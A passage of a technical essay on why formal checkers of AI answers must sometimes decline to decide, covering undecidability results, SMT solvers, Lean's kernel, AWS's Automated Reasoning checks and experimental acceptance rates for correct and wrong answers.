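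A cleverer method could handle this formula, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved in 1936 that no method can decide the validity of every formula. Robinson arithmetic has only seven axioms, so one can join them into a single sentence Q. For any program p, consider the formula "if Q, then p halts". If p halts, Robinson arithmetic proves it, so the formula is valid. If p never halts, then Q is true of the natural numbers and "p halts" is false of them, so the formula isn't valid. An algorithm that decided validity would therefore decide whether any program halts, which is again impossible.

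For a designer, this failure is milder than the one in arithmetic. With unlimited time, a checker for first-order validity can confirm every valid formula, but a sound checker for whole-number arithmetic misses some true claims however long it runs.

### Proofs that exist but are too long

Even in a decidable language, deciding whether a sentence is true can take impractically long. Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that there is a constant c > 0 such that every correct decision method for Presburger arithmetic takes more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some sentence of length n, for every large enough n. For illustration, if c were 0.1 and 100 symbols were long enough, some sentence of 100 symbols would need more than 2^1024 steps, a number with 309 digits.

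Requiring the AI system to supply a proof doesn't avoid this limit, because Fischer and Rabin's bound also applies to the length of the shortest proof, for any easily recognised set of axioms. Some provable sentences have only proofs too long for anyone to write down, even though the theory is negation-complete and Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to it. Solvers still work in practice because much of the arithmetic they receive has few or no quantifiers, so deciding it takes far less computation.

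Gödel showed in 1936 that proof length also depends on the choice of theory. Let S be the sentence "Peano arithmetic has no proof of S with fewer than 10¹⁰⁰ symbols". If such a proof existed, Peano arithmetic would have proved a falsehood, so S is true. Peano arithmetic can prove S by going through all the shorter strings and confirming that none is a proof of S, but every proof of S in Peano arithmetic has at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols. A stronger theory that proves Peano arithmetic consistent can prove S briefly, using the argument above. The same method works if 10¹⁰⁰ is replaced by any number that a computable function produces, so no computable function limits how much longer proofs can become in the weaker theory.

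New axioms can therefore help a checker even with claims it could already prove in principle, by shortening a proof enough for a machine to handle. A user waiting for a verdict can't tell whether the claim has no proof in the old theory or only an enormous one.

### Why solvers give up

Many program verifiers pass their logical conditions to an *SMT solver* (short for "satisfiability modulo theories"), which looks for a way to make a formula true given a theory such as arithmetic. To prove a claim, the solver assumes the claim is false and looks for a case in which this and all its other assumptions hold. If it can rule out every case, it has proved the claim.

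For conditions without quantifiers and with only addition, this search ends with the right answer, given enough time, but quantifiers remove that guarantee. Suppose the solver has the assumption that f(x) > x for every x. It can't try infinitely many values, so a common strategy is to apply the assumption only to terms already in the problem. If the problem contains f(3), the solver adds f(3) > 3. If the goal is instead to prove that some y has f(y) > 10, the problem contains no particular value of f, so a solver that relies on this strategy alone stops and reports "unknown". A person can fix this by adding the line "f(10) > 10", which supplies the missing term.

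A solver could try more terms, but each new one may produce others. Trying 3 gives f(3) > 3, then trying f(3) gives f(f(3)) > f(3), and so on without end. If the solver stops before finding a contradiction, it can't conclude that the claim is false, because the next term might have produced a contradiction.

Multiplying whole-number variables together causes a separate difficulty, because Matiyasevich's theorem shows that no complete method exists. Solvers therefore use partial methods, such as adding known facts about products or searching a limited range, and these can fail on a single equation. Until 2019, nobody knew whether 42 is the sum of three cubes of whole numbers, with negative ones allowed. Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland then found a solution after more than a million hours of computing. Each number in it has 17 digits, but a few multiplications are enough to confirm it,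 so a short proof existed before anyone found it.

Many solvers also lack induction. Robinson arithmetic, which has no induction axioms, proves 0 + x = x for each particular number but not for every x at once. Ordinary mathematics fills this gap in the axioms, and the user of a verifier can do the same by proving the general statement as a separate lemma.

### Correct programs that Dafny and Verus reject

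Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier that, like Verus, relies on an SMT solver. Wilf and colleagues attribute the incompleteness of both tools to Rice's theorem. But the theorem doesn't explain why a verifier rejects any particular program. In their example, a program that finds the largest element of a list, the rejection has a more ordinary cause.

A loop may run any number of times, so the verifier can't follow every pass. It needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that holds before and after each pass. The program's two annotations supply one, namely that the stored value is the largest element examined so far. Verus then has three things to prove:

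1. The invariant holds at the start, when the program has examined only the first element and stored it.
2. Each pass preserves the invariant. If the next element is larger than the stored value, the program stores it instead, and otherwise nothing changes.
3. When the loop ends, the program has examined every element, so the invariant amounts to the specification.

All three are easy for a solver, but Verus doesn't look for an invariant itself, so the correct program fails verification without the two lines of annotations.

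Stephen Cook proved in 1978 that every correct program in a simple language with loops has suitable invariants that can be expressed in the language of arithmetic. These invariants reduce the program's correctness to true statements of arithmetic. But by Gödel's theorem, the verifier's theory can't prove every such statement. For some correct programs, every choice of annotations leaves at least one condition that the theory can't prove.

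### Checking a finished proof in Lean

Checking a proof always ends if the proof includes every step. But proofs in Lean, a proof assistant, leave out many calculations. For instance, Lean can accept a proof of 2 + 2 = 4 by unfolding the definitions of 2, 4 and "+" and finding that both sides reduce to the same expression. The two sides are then *equal by definition*. Lean's kernel makes such comparisons constantly to confirm that what a proof establishes matches what the theorem states.

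No algorithm can decide this kind of equality in every case. *Encoding Lean's Type Theory in Dedukti* (Blanqui and Vaishnav, 2026), which translates Lean's proofs into a common format for proof assistants, concludes that any checker for Lean that always finishes must therefore fail to recognise some correct proofs.

*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024), which describes an independent checker for Lean written in Lean itself, gives an example, only a few lines long, in which Lean has to confirm that a certain expression equals 1 by definition and the calculation never ends. The construction, adapted from one by Thierry Coquand and Andreas Abel, combines three features of Lean: a statement may generalise over all statements, including itself; any two proofs of the same statement count as equal; and some calculations may depend on a proof. Lean's kernel has timeouts and depth limits in many places to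 stop such calculations, and Carneiro's checker stops after 1,000 nested calls.

Limits of this kind cause false rejections but don't affect soundness. The same is true of another shortcut in Lean's equality test. In Rute's discussion thread *What is the subject reduction debate?* (2022), Carneiro shows expressions A, B and C for which Lean accepts A = B and B = C by definition but rejects A = C. The ideal relation, in which A = C would follow, is undecidable. A user can still prove A = C by citing the two equalities that Lean accepts.

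Carneiro adds that slow comparisons are a far more common nuisance than rejected proofs. *Growing Mathlib* (2025), on the upkeep of Lean's main mathematics library, likewise treats equality by definition as a performance issue. A comparison can trigger an arbitrarily complex calculation, so the maintainers mark some definitions for Lean not to unfold. One change that reduced this unfolding cut type-checking time by 5% and halved compilation times for many files.

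The alternative is to put the calculations back into the proof. *Quadratic type checking for objective type theory* (2021) describes a theory without definitional equality, in which the proof must justify every such step explicitly. Checking time then grows at most with the square of the input's length, but the proofs are longer. That may be a good tradeoff for an AI system that writes its own proofs, since tedium is less of a problem for a machine than for a person.

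### Completeness inside a declared domain

These results suggest that a designer should ask where a checker is complete. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) builds a grading scheme on that question, sorting checkers of language-model reasoning by what their verdicts are based on.

| Level | Basis of the verdict | What acceptance guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The model's own word | Nothing |
| L1 | Rules taken from the text of the problem | The answer fits the rules |
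| L2 | An independent standard, such as a known answer | The proposed answers are correct |
| L3 | A decidable form of one property | Also, no answer is missing |
| L4 | A proof system for a whole class of properties | The same, across the class |
| L5 | Any property whatever | Impossible to achieve |

Yin uses "completeness" to mean that no answer is missing. In one test, a model gave a = 2 for a problem whose solutions were 0 and 2. A checker that substituted 2 into the problem accepted the answer, while one that computed the whole solution set rejected it. Under the definitions used here, the substitution checker was sound for the claim "2 is a solution" but not for "2 is the only solution". Yin's step from L2 to L3 therefore makes the checker sound for a stronger claim, but doesn't necessarily make it accept more truths.

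The scheme's most useful rule is that a checker at L3 or L4 must declare its domain in advance, by a test on the form of the input. "Polynomial equations up to degree 4" is a valid domain. The rule excludes "whatever the solver manages to solve", because every solver is complete on that domain. Yin justifies the cut-off at degree 4 by the lack of a general formula for higher degrees. The cut-off is needlessly low for real solutions, since Tarski's method can count and locate them at any degree.

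Yin gives three reasons why L5 is impossible. Rice's theorem rules out a universal decider for the behaviour of programs. Claims about the world, such as a medical diagnosis, depend on facts that no formal system contains. Some questions have no correct answer. Only the first reason is a theorem, and it does not rule out checkers such as the one for first-order logic, which accepts every valid formula without deciding validity. Yin also classes Lean's kernel as L4, arguing that proof checking is decidable, but this conflicts with the results on definitional equality.

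The grades are not yet reliable either. Four language models independently graded about 50 checkers and agreed well with one another, scoring 0.77 to 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed less with Yin, scoring only about 0.43 to 0.55, and no independent human graders took part.

DoVerifier, a checker for causal reasoning, is an example of what a checker can achieve in a well-chosen domain. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces it. DoVerifier compares a model's answer with a reference answer, both written as expressions such as P(F | do(B)), the probability of F if someone intervenes to set B. In one example, the reference is P(F | do(B)) and the model writes P(F | do(A), do(B), do(C), D). The two are equal if intervening on A and C makes no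 difference to F and observing D gives no further information about F once B is set. A diagram of causes and effects determines whether these conditions hold.

DoVerifier applies every permitted rule to the model's expression, then to each result, until it reaches the reference or a depth limit. If it doesn't reach the reference within the limit, it returns no derivation. He and colleagues prove that without the limit, the search always ends and finds every derivation that exists, because a diagram with finitely many variables allows only finitely many expressions. Ten variables, each of which is an outcome, an observation, an intervention or absent, allow about a million expressions (4¹⁰). Fifty variables allow about 10³⁰, which is too many to search, so in practice the limit is still needed.

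In the first test by He and colleagues, DoVerifier confirmed every one of more than 10,000 pairs of expressions. The result is weaker than it looks because they had generated every pair with one to four rule applications and set the depth limit at five. The second test used four language models' answers to questions from CLadder, a set of causal problems. For one model, Mistral-7B, exact text matching accepted 58% of the answers and DoVerifier accepted 94%. When GPT-4o judged another model's answers, it accepted only 58%, although 80% matched the reference exactly, so it must have rejected many exact matches.

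DoVerifier's completeness proof also covers only derivations in its own language, which contains only single probabilities and so excludes the sums that causal analysts use to adjust for a common cause. DoVerifier's soundness assumes that the diagram is right, and in the CLadder test the language model supplied the diagram.

### How often is the gap Gödel's?

No one seems to have measured how often a practical checker fails on a claim because the claim has no proof in the checker's theory. In the thread that Rute began, the mathematician Sébastien Gouëzel writes that undecidability "never shows up" in practice outside very specific areas of set theory. Carneiro disagrees and points out that mathematicians still have jobs, because nobody has found a way to automate mathematics. They are partly talking about different things, since Gouëzel means sentences that the axioms leave undecided, while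 Carneiro also has in mind the lack of a general method for finding proofs.

Published success rates don't show how often failures come from a checker's incompleteness. On the largest benchmark that Wilf and colleagues use, an earlier system solved 63.4% of the tasks within ten attempts, and their model reached 83.6% after training on more problems. The improvement shows that many failures came from the model. But the tasks derive from Dafny programs that had already passed verification, so the benchmark leaves out programs that no one can verify. During training, they label a problem "impossible" if all ten attempts at it fail, but those failures don't establish whether a proof exists. Carneiro reports that his limit of 1,000 nested calls is enough to check all of Lean's library, but the library has the same bias as the benchmark, because it contains only proofs that Lean had already accepted.

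It would be hard to measure more accurately how often a failure to find a proof is due to Gödel incompleteness. Finding a proof later rules out incompleteness as the cause, but continued failure doesn't show whether a proof exists. Proving that none exists is usually a research result in itself.

In ordinary verification work, the known causes of failure are missing invariants, terms or lemmas, and calculations that take too long. Each can be fixed without new axioms. Most known undecided sentences come from set theory or were constructed deliberately. Gödel's gap therefore probably accounts for a small share of the failures on everyday programs, though that is a judgement from examples, not a measured rate. When a checker fails to prove a claim, the sensible first response is to add annotations or allow more time.

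## How does a checker decline to decide?

A checker that stops searching before it finds a proof has no grounds for answering "true" or "false", so it needs a third verdict. Solvers print this verdict as "unknown". The simplest checker of this kind searches for a proof of the claim and a proof of its negation side by side, up to a fixed limit:

```
def check(claim, budget):
    for text in first_strings(budget):
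        if is_proof(text, claim):
            return "accept"
        if is_proof(text, negation(claim)):
            return "refute"
    return "unknown"
```

Here `first_strings` lists strings of symbols in order of length, up to the number the budget allows, and `is_proof` is an ordinary proof check. The checker has to alternate between searching for a proof of the claim and searching for a refutation. If it searched for a proof first, with no limit, it would never refute a false claim.

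### What the budget changes

If the theory is sound, this checker is sound at any budget. It accepts a claim only after finding a proof of it, so the claim is true, and it refutes a claim only after finding a proof of the negation, so the claim is false. With a smaller budget, the checker tries fewer strings and returns "unknown" more often, but it still needs a proof to accept or refute a claim.

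A larger budget can turn "unknown" into a verdict but cannot reverse a verdict. The longer run starts with the same strings in the same order, so it reaches any verdict the shorter run reached. If the shorter run found nothing, the longer one continues and may find a proof.

A new version of a practical solver may search in a different order and return "unknown" for a claim that the old version proved. This is annoying, but it doesn't make either version unsound. If one solver accepts a formula and another refutes it, however, at least one of them has a bug, because two sound solvers can never return opposite verdicts on the same formula.

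This fails if the theory is inconsistent, because every claim and its negation then have proofs, and the verdict depends on which proof the checker finds first. A well-designed checker therefore also tests its premises for contradictions.

No algorithm can compute, for every claim, a search budget large enough to find a proof if one exists. A sound theory that contains Robinson arithmetic proves "program p halts" exactly when p halts, so a search with such a budget would decide the halting problem. When a checker returns "unknown", this does not show that the claim has no proof, however long the search ran.

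### Reasons for not accepting a claim

Suppose a company grants parental leave to exactly those employees who have worked there for at least a year and have submitted a certain form. A checker might fail to accept a claim for any of these reasons:

- The premises refute it. "Ana, who joined three months ago, qualifies" contradicts the policy.
- It does not follow from the premises, though it is consistent with them. "Ben, who joined two years ago, qualifies" is true if Ben has submitted the form and false if he hasn't.
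- The theory leaves it undecided, as Peano arithmetic does with Goodstein's theorem.
- The checker ran out of time or memory, and a proof or refutation may exist.
- The checker could not formalise it. "Ben deserves more leave" has no counterpart in a policy about dates and forms.

For both Ben's claim and Goodstein's theorem, the premises imply neither the statement nor its negation. The leave policy covers many possible situations, and Ben's claim is true in some and false in others, so asking Ben about the form settles whether it is true in his case. Goodstein's theorem is about the ordinary whole numbers, where it is true, and no further fact about a particular case would help. Proving it requires adding a stronger axiom to Peano arithmetic.

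A checker can show that a claim does not follow by producing a case in which the premises are true and the claim is false, such as Ben without his form. If the rules are valid, this one case shows that no proof exists. Anyone can check the case, and a longer search won't change the result, whereas "unknown" means only that the search ended.

An SMT solver can make this distinction if the checker asks the right questions. For any set of formulas, the solver returns "sat" if it finds a case that satisfies them all, "unsat" if it shows that no case does, and "unknown" otherwise. Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequent-Prover*, train language models to put reasoning problems to the solver Z3, and they sort its replies like this:

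| Premises alone | Premises and claim | Premises and negated claim | Status of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| unsat | any | any | None, because the premises conflict |
| sat | any | unsat | Follows |
| sat | unsat | any | Refuted |
| sat | sat | sat | Possible but does not follow |
| any other combination | | | Unresolved |

The last row also covers timeouts, crashes and syntax errors, and it can hide useful information. If the solver returns "sat" for the premises with the negated claim but "unknown" for the premises with the claim, it has shown that the claim does not follow from the premises, but not whether the premises refute it.

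The status "uncertain" is easily confused with a failure to decide. FOLIO, one of the benchmarks that Ganguly and colleagues use, gives short sets of premises in English and asks whether a conclusion is true, false or uncertain. "Uncertain" here means that the premises imply neither the conclusion nor its negation, which a solver can prove. A program that answers "uncertain" whenever its solver times out would get credit for timing out on problems where that is the correct answer. If a third of the problems had that label, a program whose solver always timed out would score 33%, so a fair test needs a separate answer for "no result".

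### How Amazon's checker works

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a checker that distinguishes most of these cases. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes the checker, which is called ARc, short for Automated Reasoning checks. A company supplies a document such as its refund policy, and ARc checks a chatbot's answers against it.

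ARc first uses a language model to turn the document, piece by piece, into formal variables and rules, such as "if it is low season, the admission fee is 0.75 times the base fee". A solver checks the rules for contradictions, and people can read them in structured English, test them and correct them.

When the chatbot answers a question, several language models independently translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion. In "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park", the premise is that the visitor has at least $50 and the conclusion is that they can enter the park. The solver then compares the translations by meaning, so it treats "age is over 65" and "age is not 65 or less" as the same.

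ARc gives each pair of premises P and conclusion C a confidence score, the share of translations that support it. A translation supports the pair if it implies "if P then C" and does not rule out P. Without the second condition, a translation that contradicted P would count as support, because "if P then C" is trivially true when P is false. Suppose two of three models produce translations in which the park admits the visitor, and the third produces the opposite. The two readings score 2/3 and 1/3. By default ARc requires full agreement, so it returns neither as a verdict and instead shows the caller two competing translations and a case in which they differ.

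If the models do agree, the solver tests the pair against the policy's rules, M. ARc returns one of seven findings:

| Finding | Condition |
|---|---|
| Valid | M and P together imply C |
| Invalid | M and P together imply that C is false |
| Satisfiable | M and P together imply neither |
| Impossible | M implies that P is false |
| TranslationAmbiguous | The confidence score is below the threshold |
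| TooComplex | The text or its translation needs too many tokens |
| NoTranslations | The models cannot express the text in the policy's variables |

"Impossible" must take priority over "Valid" and "Invalid". If M rules out P, M and P together are contradictory and imply everything, so the conditions for "Valid" and "Invalid" also hold. Bayless and colleagues encountered this case with an airline's refund policy. One rule refused a refund to anyone who did not travel on a flight that operated, and another granted one to anyone the airline had denied boarding. For a passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated, the rules imply both "refund" and "no refund". ARc returned "Impossible" together with the two rules, which showed that the formalisation had missed an exception stated later in the document.

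The table has no row for a solver that returns "unknown", although ARc needs one. Its rule language leaves out quantifiers but allows multiplication of whole-number variables, and by Matiyasevich's theorem no solver can settle every question of that kind. An "unknown" result doesn't belong under "Satisfiable", which requires the solver to have shown that neither implication holds. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, part of the current user guide, partly fills the gap by warning that non-linear arithmetic may cause a timeout or a "TooComplex" result, so "TooComplex" now covers more than long texts.

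Agreement among translations is evidence that they are right, but several models can misread the text in the same way. The solver would then give a correct verdict on the wrong formula, so ARc can still accept wrong answers, as it sometimes did in tests.

### The park-admission example

Bayless and colleagues illustrate the checker with a park's price list. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in low season. People over 65 get 40% off, but any discount carries a $10 processing fee. Visitors can pay up to half the resulting fee in credits worth $1 each, which they buy in blocks of five for $3. Using credits caps the discount at 25%. Visitors also pay a 10% tax on whatever they spend.

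A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in low season, and the chatbot says no. The answer depends on credits:

| | No credits | 15 credits |
|---|---|---|
| Low-season price | $37.50 | $37.50 |
| After the discount | $22.50 | $28.125 |
| With the processing fee | $32.50 | $38.125 |
| Cash spent, including $9 for any credits | $32.50 | $32.125 |
| With tax | $35.75 | $35.34 |

The visitor is 35 cents short without credits but gets in with 6 cents to spare with 15 credits, even though the fee is higher. No other number of credits works, because 10 would bring the total to $37.54 and 20 would exceed half the fee.

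ARc returns "Satisfiable" and gives two cases, one with three blocks of credits, where entry is allowed, and one with none, where entry is refused. Bayless and colleagues asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, to judge the same answer, and both called it valid. Both models dismissed credits because of the lower discount, without working out the total.

On the ordinary reading of the question, though, the chatbot's answer is wrong. The visitor asked whether $35.40 could be enough, and it could, because they can buy credits. ARc treats the number of credits as a missing fact about the visitor, like Ben's form, but the visitor can choose that number. ARc would return "Invalid" only if the park admitted the visitor however many credits they bought. So a caller that takes "Satisfiable" to mean "incomplete but not wrong" would misjudge this answer, and should look at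 the counterexample instead.

In the printed output, the variable for the final admission fee is $38.125 before tax in one case and $35.75 after tax in the other, so comparing them would be misleading. The calculation above still supports the finding.

### What has changed since the paper

AWS's technical reference for programmers, *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningFinding*, lists the same seven findings as the paper. Customers can now set the confidence threshold anywhere from 0 to 1. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* warns that a lower threshold gives more definite findings but raises the risk of incorrect translations.

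The user guide also says that a "Valid" finding covers only the parts of the text that the models translated. AWS's example is "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note", which may be found "Valid" if the policy has a variable for having a note but none for whether the note is genuine. The finding will probably list "fake doctor's note" as untranslated, but the caller has to look for it.

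*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) announces two automatic ways to revise a policy, which AWS added in June 2026. One changes the policy until it passes tests that the customer has written, though the policy can still be wrong in cases the tests don't cover. The other rewrites the descriptions of variables to make ambiguous translations rarer, which should make the checker decline less often. But the models can agree on a translation more often without being right more often, so someone who knows the policy still has to confirm that the new descriptions mean what the company intended.

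### What the caller should do with "unknown"

ARc does not block anything. It returns its findings, and the application that called it decides what to do.

The safest approach is to refuse by default. *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026), an AWS article for start-ups, describes a separate AWS product that applies this approach to AI agents. A gateway blocks every action unless a written policy explicitly permits it, and a policy that forbids an action overrides any that permits it. The equivalent for a chatbot is a message saying that it could not verify an answer.

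Refusing by default protects the user only if the checker has to prove that an action is permitted. An "unknown" result then blocks the action. If the checker instead has to prove that the action is forbidden, the same result allows it.

The caller can also run the same claim again with a larger budget, which is harmless for the reasons given above. But if a language model rewrites the answer, the checker judges a new claim. The rewrite often succeeds by claiming less. For example, "You qualify for leave" becomes "You qualify for leave if you have submitted the form", which does follow from the policy. Bayless and colleagues tested this on policies from six businesses, giving the model ARc's feedback after each attempt. The share of answers that ARc rated "Valid" rose from 10.8% to 43.9% in three rounds, mainly because the model added missing conditions to "Satisfiable" answers. Rewriting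 helped less with answers that ARc could not translate, because the policy's variables usually needed fixing in those cases.

Repeated attempts are safe only with a sound checker. If a checker wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, and its errors are independent, it has a 9.6% chance of accepting at least one of ten bad answers. Errors may be more common when the model adapts its answer to the checker's feedback. Bayless and colleagues included 14 questions that human annotators had marked as unanswerable from the source text, and allowed up to ten rewrites of each answer. ARc eventually accepted an answer to one of the 14 questions. A panel of three language-model judges accepted answers to nine, and a single judge accepted answers to all 14. AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application* recommends a limit of two to five rounds, after which the application should return a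 warning or a standard message.

Sometimes the checker needs information that no rewrite can supply. A "Satisfiable" finding comes with one case in which the answer is right and one in which it is wrong, and the difference between them suggests what to ask the user. When a solver returns "unknown" for a mathematical claim, the missing information is more often a lemma, such as the line "f(10) > 10" in the earlier example. The AI system can propose the lemma, as long as the checker proves it before using it. The AI system cannot supply a missing premise about the user this way, because the checker cannot test whether the premise is true.

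Other cases need a person. The airline's policy said that passengers may be entitled to a refund after a delay of at least five hours, but not whether this applied to people who took the delayed flight. More computing can't settle that, because someone at the airline has to decide.

Having people review the exchanges a checker declines can easily cost more than running the checker. Buliani and colleagues estimate that a reviewer earning $40 an hour handles about 50 exchanges an hour, or 80 cents each, and that checking 100,000 exchanges a month automatically costs $13.60. They present this as a saving over reviewing every exchange by hand, which would cost $80,000. But if the checker declined 10% of the exchanges and people reviewed all of those, the review would still cost $8,000. The saving therefore depends almost entirely on how often the checker declines and what is done with the exchanges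 it declines.

### Reading "unknown" as false or as true

A caller that treats "unknown" as "false" contradicts itself. The search is symmetrical, so if it returns "unknown" for a claim, it also returns "unknown" for the claim's negation, and the caller would count both as false. Treating "unknown" as "true" is also contradictory, because both would then count as true.

A checker might return "unknown" for the claim that a coding agent never writes a file outside its working folder. A caller that treats this as "false" will report a security fault that nobody has found, and one that treats it as "true" will release an agent that may have such a fault. The caller can hold the agent back while the answer is unknown, because doing so doesn't assert that the agent is unsafe.

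Failure to find something sometimes does justify answering "false". If an airline's timetable lists all its flights and a search of the whole timetable finds no flight to Oslo on Sunday, there isn't one. The conclusion follows because the list is complete and the search finished, but a solver that times out meets neither condition.

Code can treat "unknown" as "true" by accident. AWS's integration guide includes sample code that combines several findings by taking the worst one, but the code ranks "NoTranslations" as better than "Valid". If the checker verifies one claim in a response and can't translate another, the overall result is "Valid". Elsewhere in its documentation, AWS tells customers to treat "NoTranslations" as a warning sign.

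A check can also fail to run. In one of AWS's interfaces, a programmer has to mark the text that needs checking. If they forget, the request still succeeds, and the only sign that nothing was checked is a usage counter that reads zero. An application that looks only for bad findings would serve the unchecked answer.

### Logics that tolerate contradictions

ARc gives no verdict on a question if the premises conflict with the rules. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every claim. Suppose A and "not A" are both premises, and let B be any claim. A implies "A or B", and "A or B" together with "not A" implies B. *Paraconsistent* logics allow reasoning to continue despite a contradiction. They block this argument, usually by giving up one of its two steps, so a contradiction about one subject doesn't imply every claim about other subjects.

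Declining to decide is useful with language models because they give contradictory answers. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) describes a reasoning program that queries a language model twice about each basic statement, once on whether it can verify the statement and once on whether it can refute it. The replies are independent, so the model can do either, both or neither. For example, a model could not verify the claim that America was discovered in 1492, because indigenous peoples and Norse explorers arrived earlier, and could not refute it, because it is accurate from a European point of view.

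In an extended version of the paper, Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2026) report how often each combination occurred. Averaged over GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, the results on 400 factual question-and-answer pairs were as follows:

| Can verify | Can refute | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 23% |
| No | Yes | 36% |
| Yes | Yes | 31% |
| No | No | 11% |

The models both affirmed and denied almost a third of the answers. These models are now old, and their rates varied widely. With one style of prompt, the GPT models did both for 59% of the answers and neither for close to 0%, while the Claude models did both for 20% and neither for 30%. So affirming and denying the same answer may reflect a model's readiness to agree with whatever it is asked as much as the evidence for the claim.

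Allen and colleagues treat "both" and "neither" as reasons to decline. On the remaining 58% of the pairs, the models scored 0.74 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.66 when they had to answer "true" or "false" for every pair. Some of that gain may come from skipping hard pairs, so a fairer comparison would let the true-or-false method skip as many.

Their main demonstration is about drug safety. They wrote 28 general rules and 200 facts about particular drugs, and deliberately made some of the rules false. One false rule was that benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, are not addictive. The program combined this rule with the fact that Valium is a benzodiazepine and inferred that Valium is not addictive. It then consulted GPT-4o, which refuted the conclusion. The program kept both the inference and the refutation and flagged the conflict.

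The program inferred 712 further statements and flagged 92 conflicts. In 25 of these, the rules implied that an opioid was non-addictive, and in 11, that a beta-blocker was safe for people with asthma. The model could neither verify nor refute two other statements. One was that aspirin is safe for the heart, which is disputable because low doses protect some patients but can cause bleeding in others. Despite the conflicts, the program could still use the correct rules, for example to infer that ibuprofen relieves pain. Because Allen and colleagues planted the errors themselves, the demonstration shows that the method can keep contradictions from disrupting other inferences, but not how well it would find mistakes in a real medical database.

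"Sound and complete" in the paper's title applies to the rules of inference. Allen and colleagues prove that the rules derive exactly what follows from the model's judgements, whatever they are, but they state that the proof does not cover whether the judgements are correct. A checker built this way is therefore not sound in the sense used here. If GPT-4o had wrongly confirmed that Valium is not addictive, the program would have found no conflict and accepted the false conclusion.

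## How many correct answers does a cautious checker turn away?

In the main test of Amazon's checker ARc, the strictest setting rejected 84% of the correct answers. It also accepted a few wrong ones, even though ARc uses an exact solver. A checker of plain-language claims depends on a language model to translate the text into logic, and the model sometimes mistranslates it, so only experiments can show how often such a checker is wrong.

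### How an exact solver returns a wrong verdict

Ganguly and colleagues point out that a model translating a text into logic can leave out a premise, reverse an implication, add assumptions that contradict each other, or encode a different problem. After any of these errors, the solver checks the wrong formula.

Ambiguity in the source text can also cause errors. The airline policy that Bayless and colleagues formalised leaves unclear whether its five-hour delay rule covers people who took the delayed flight. One translation is "if the delay is at least five hours, a refund is due". Another adds "and the passenger did not travel", a condition the policy states in other cases. If a passenger flew six hours late and the chatbot promises a refund, the promise follows from the first translation but not from the second. The policy also leaves unclear what happens if a death occurs on the day of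 travel instead of before it. A formal rule has to fix one reading, and a model's reading may differ from the airline's.

Some of these errors are easier to catch than others. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which describes a system that checks AI agents' actions against written rules, recommends confirming that every requirement in the text has at least one formal rule. This finds missing rules but not wrong ones. Comparing verdicts also misses some errors. If a model translates "five hours" as "six hours", a test about an eight-hour delay still gives the right result. *LEANGUARD* (2026), a paper on checking agents' tool calls, cites work on a trained model that looks for wrong translations that leave the verdict unchanged.

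*Position* (2026), which argues for combining neural networks with symbolic checkers, claims that a system keeps its guarantee if a language model does the translating and a sound program such as Lean's kernel does the checking. That guarantee covers the formal sentence, but not whether the sentence matches the original claim. The paper's example is a set of mathematics problems on which a system scored 95%. Those problems come with formal statements, so nobody has to translate the claims. With a refund policy, translation is the step most likely to fail.

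### What ARc accepted and rejected

Bayless and colleagues tested ARc on ConditionalQA-logic, their dataset of questions about policy documents, where the answers hold only under certain conditions. They started with 349 correct answers and made incorrect ones by altering them. For example, they could turn "you can claim if you are over 18" into "you can claim", which leaves out a necessary condition, or into "you cannot claim if you are over 18", which is false. The altered answers, together with 14 questions that the documents don't answer, gave 173 answers that a checker should not accept. Nobody corrected the formal policies by hand before the test.

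The table calls every answer that should not pass "wrong", including the merely incomplete ones. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

| Method | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | "Soundness" as ARc's makers define it | Acceptances that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARc, all three translations agree | 163 of 1,047 (15.6%) | 13 of 519 (2.5%) | 99.2% | 7.4% |
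| ARc, two of three agree | 213 (20.3%) | 21 (4.0%) | 98.7% | 9.0% |
| ARc, one translation | 332 (31.7%) | 22 (4.2%) | 98.6% | 6.2% |
| Three language-model judges, all agree | 304 (29.0%) | 26 (5.0%) | 98.3% | 7.9% |
| RefChecker | 917 (87.6%) | 245 (47.2%) | 84.4% | 21.1% |

RefChecker uses a language model to compare the claims in an answer with the source document. It accepted most of the correct answers, but also almost half of the wrong ones.

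Requiring three translations to agree is supposed to make an acceptance more trustworthy. Compared with a single translation, it removed 9 of the 22 wrong acceptances, but also 169 of the 332 correct ones, so the share of acceptances that were wrong went from 6.2% to 7.4%. That difference is too small to show that agreement made acceptances less reliable, but there is no sign that it made them more reliable. The counts are three times the size of the dataset, presumably because each method ran three times, so the 13 remaining wrong acceptances may involve as few as five different answers.

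Agreement also can't remove mistakes that all the translators share. *Verification Trap* (2026) reports a similar effect in code generation, where a model writes tests and uses them to choose among 64 candidate programs. When the tests were based on a false premise, raising their number from 5 to 30 hardly changed how often the model picked a wrong program on one benchmark, and changed it only a little on another.

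ARc with one translation accepted more correct answers and fewer wrong ones than the three judges did. Some of this advantage may come from the extracted rules rather than the solver. When the judges read ARc's rules instead of the original document, they accepted fewer wrong answers (18, down from 26) but also fewer correct ones (259, down from 304). Most of the competing methods ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which is now several generations old, so the comparison is weak evidence about today's judges.

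### What "99% sound" measures

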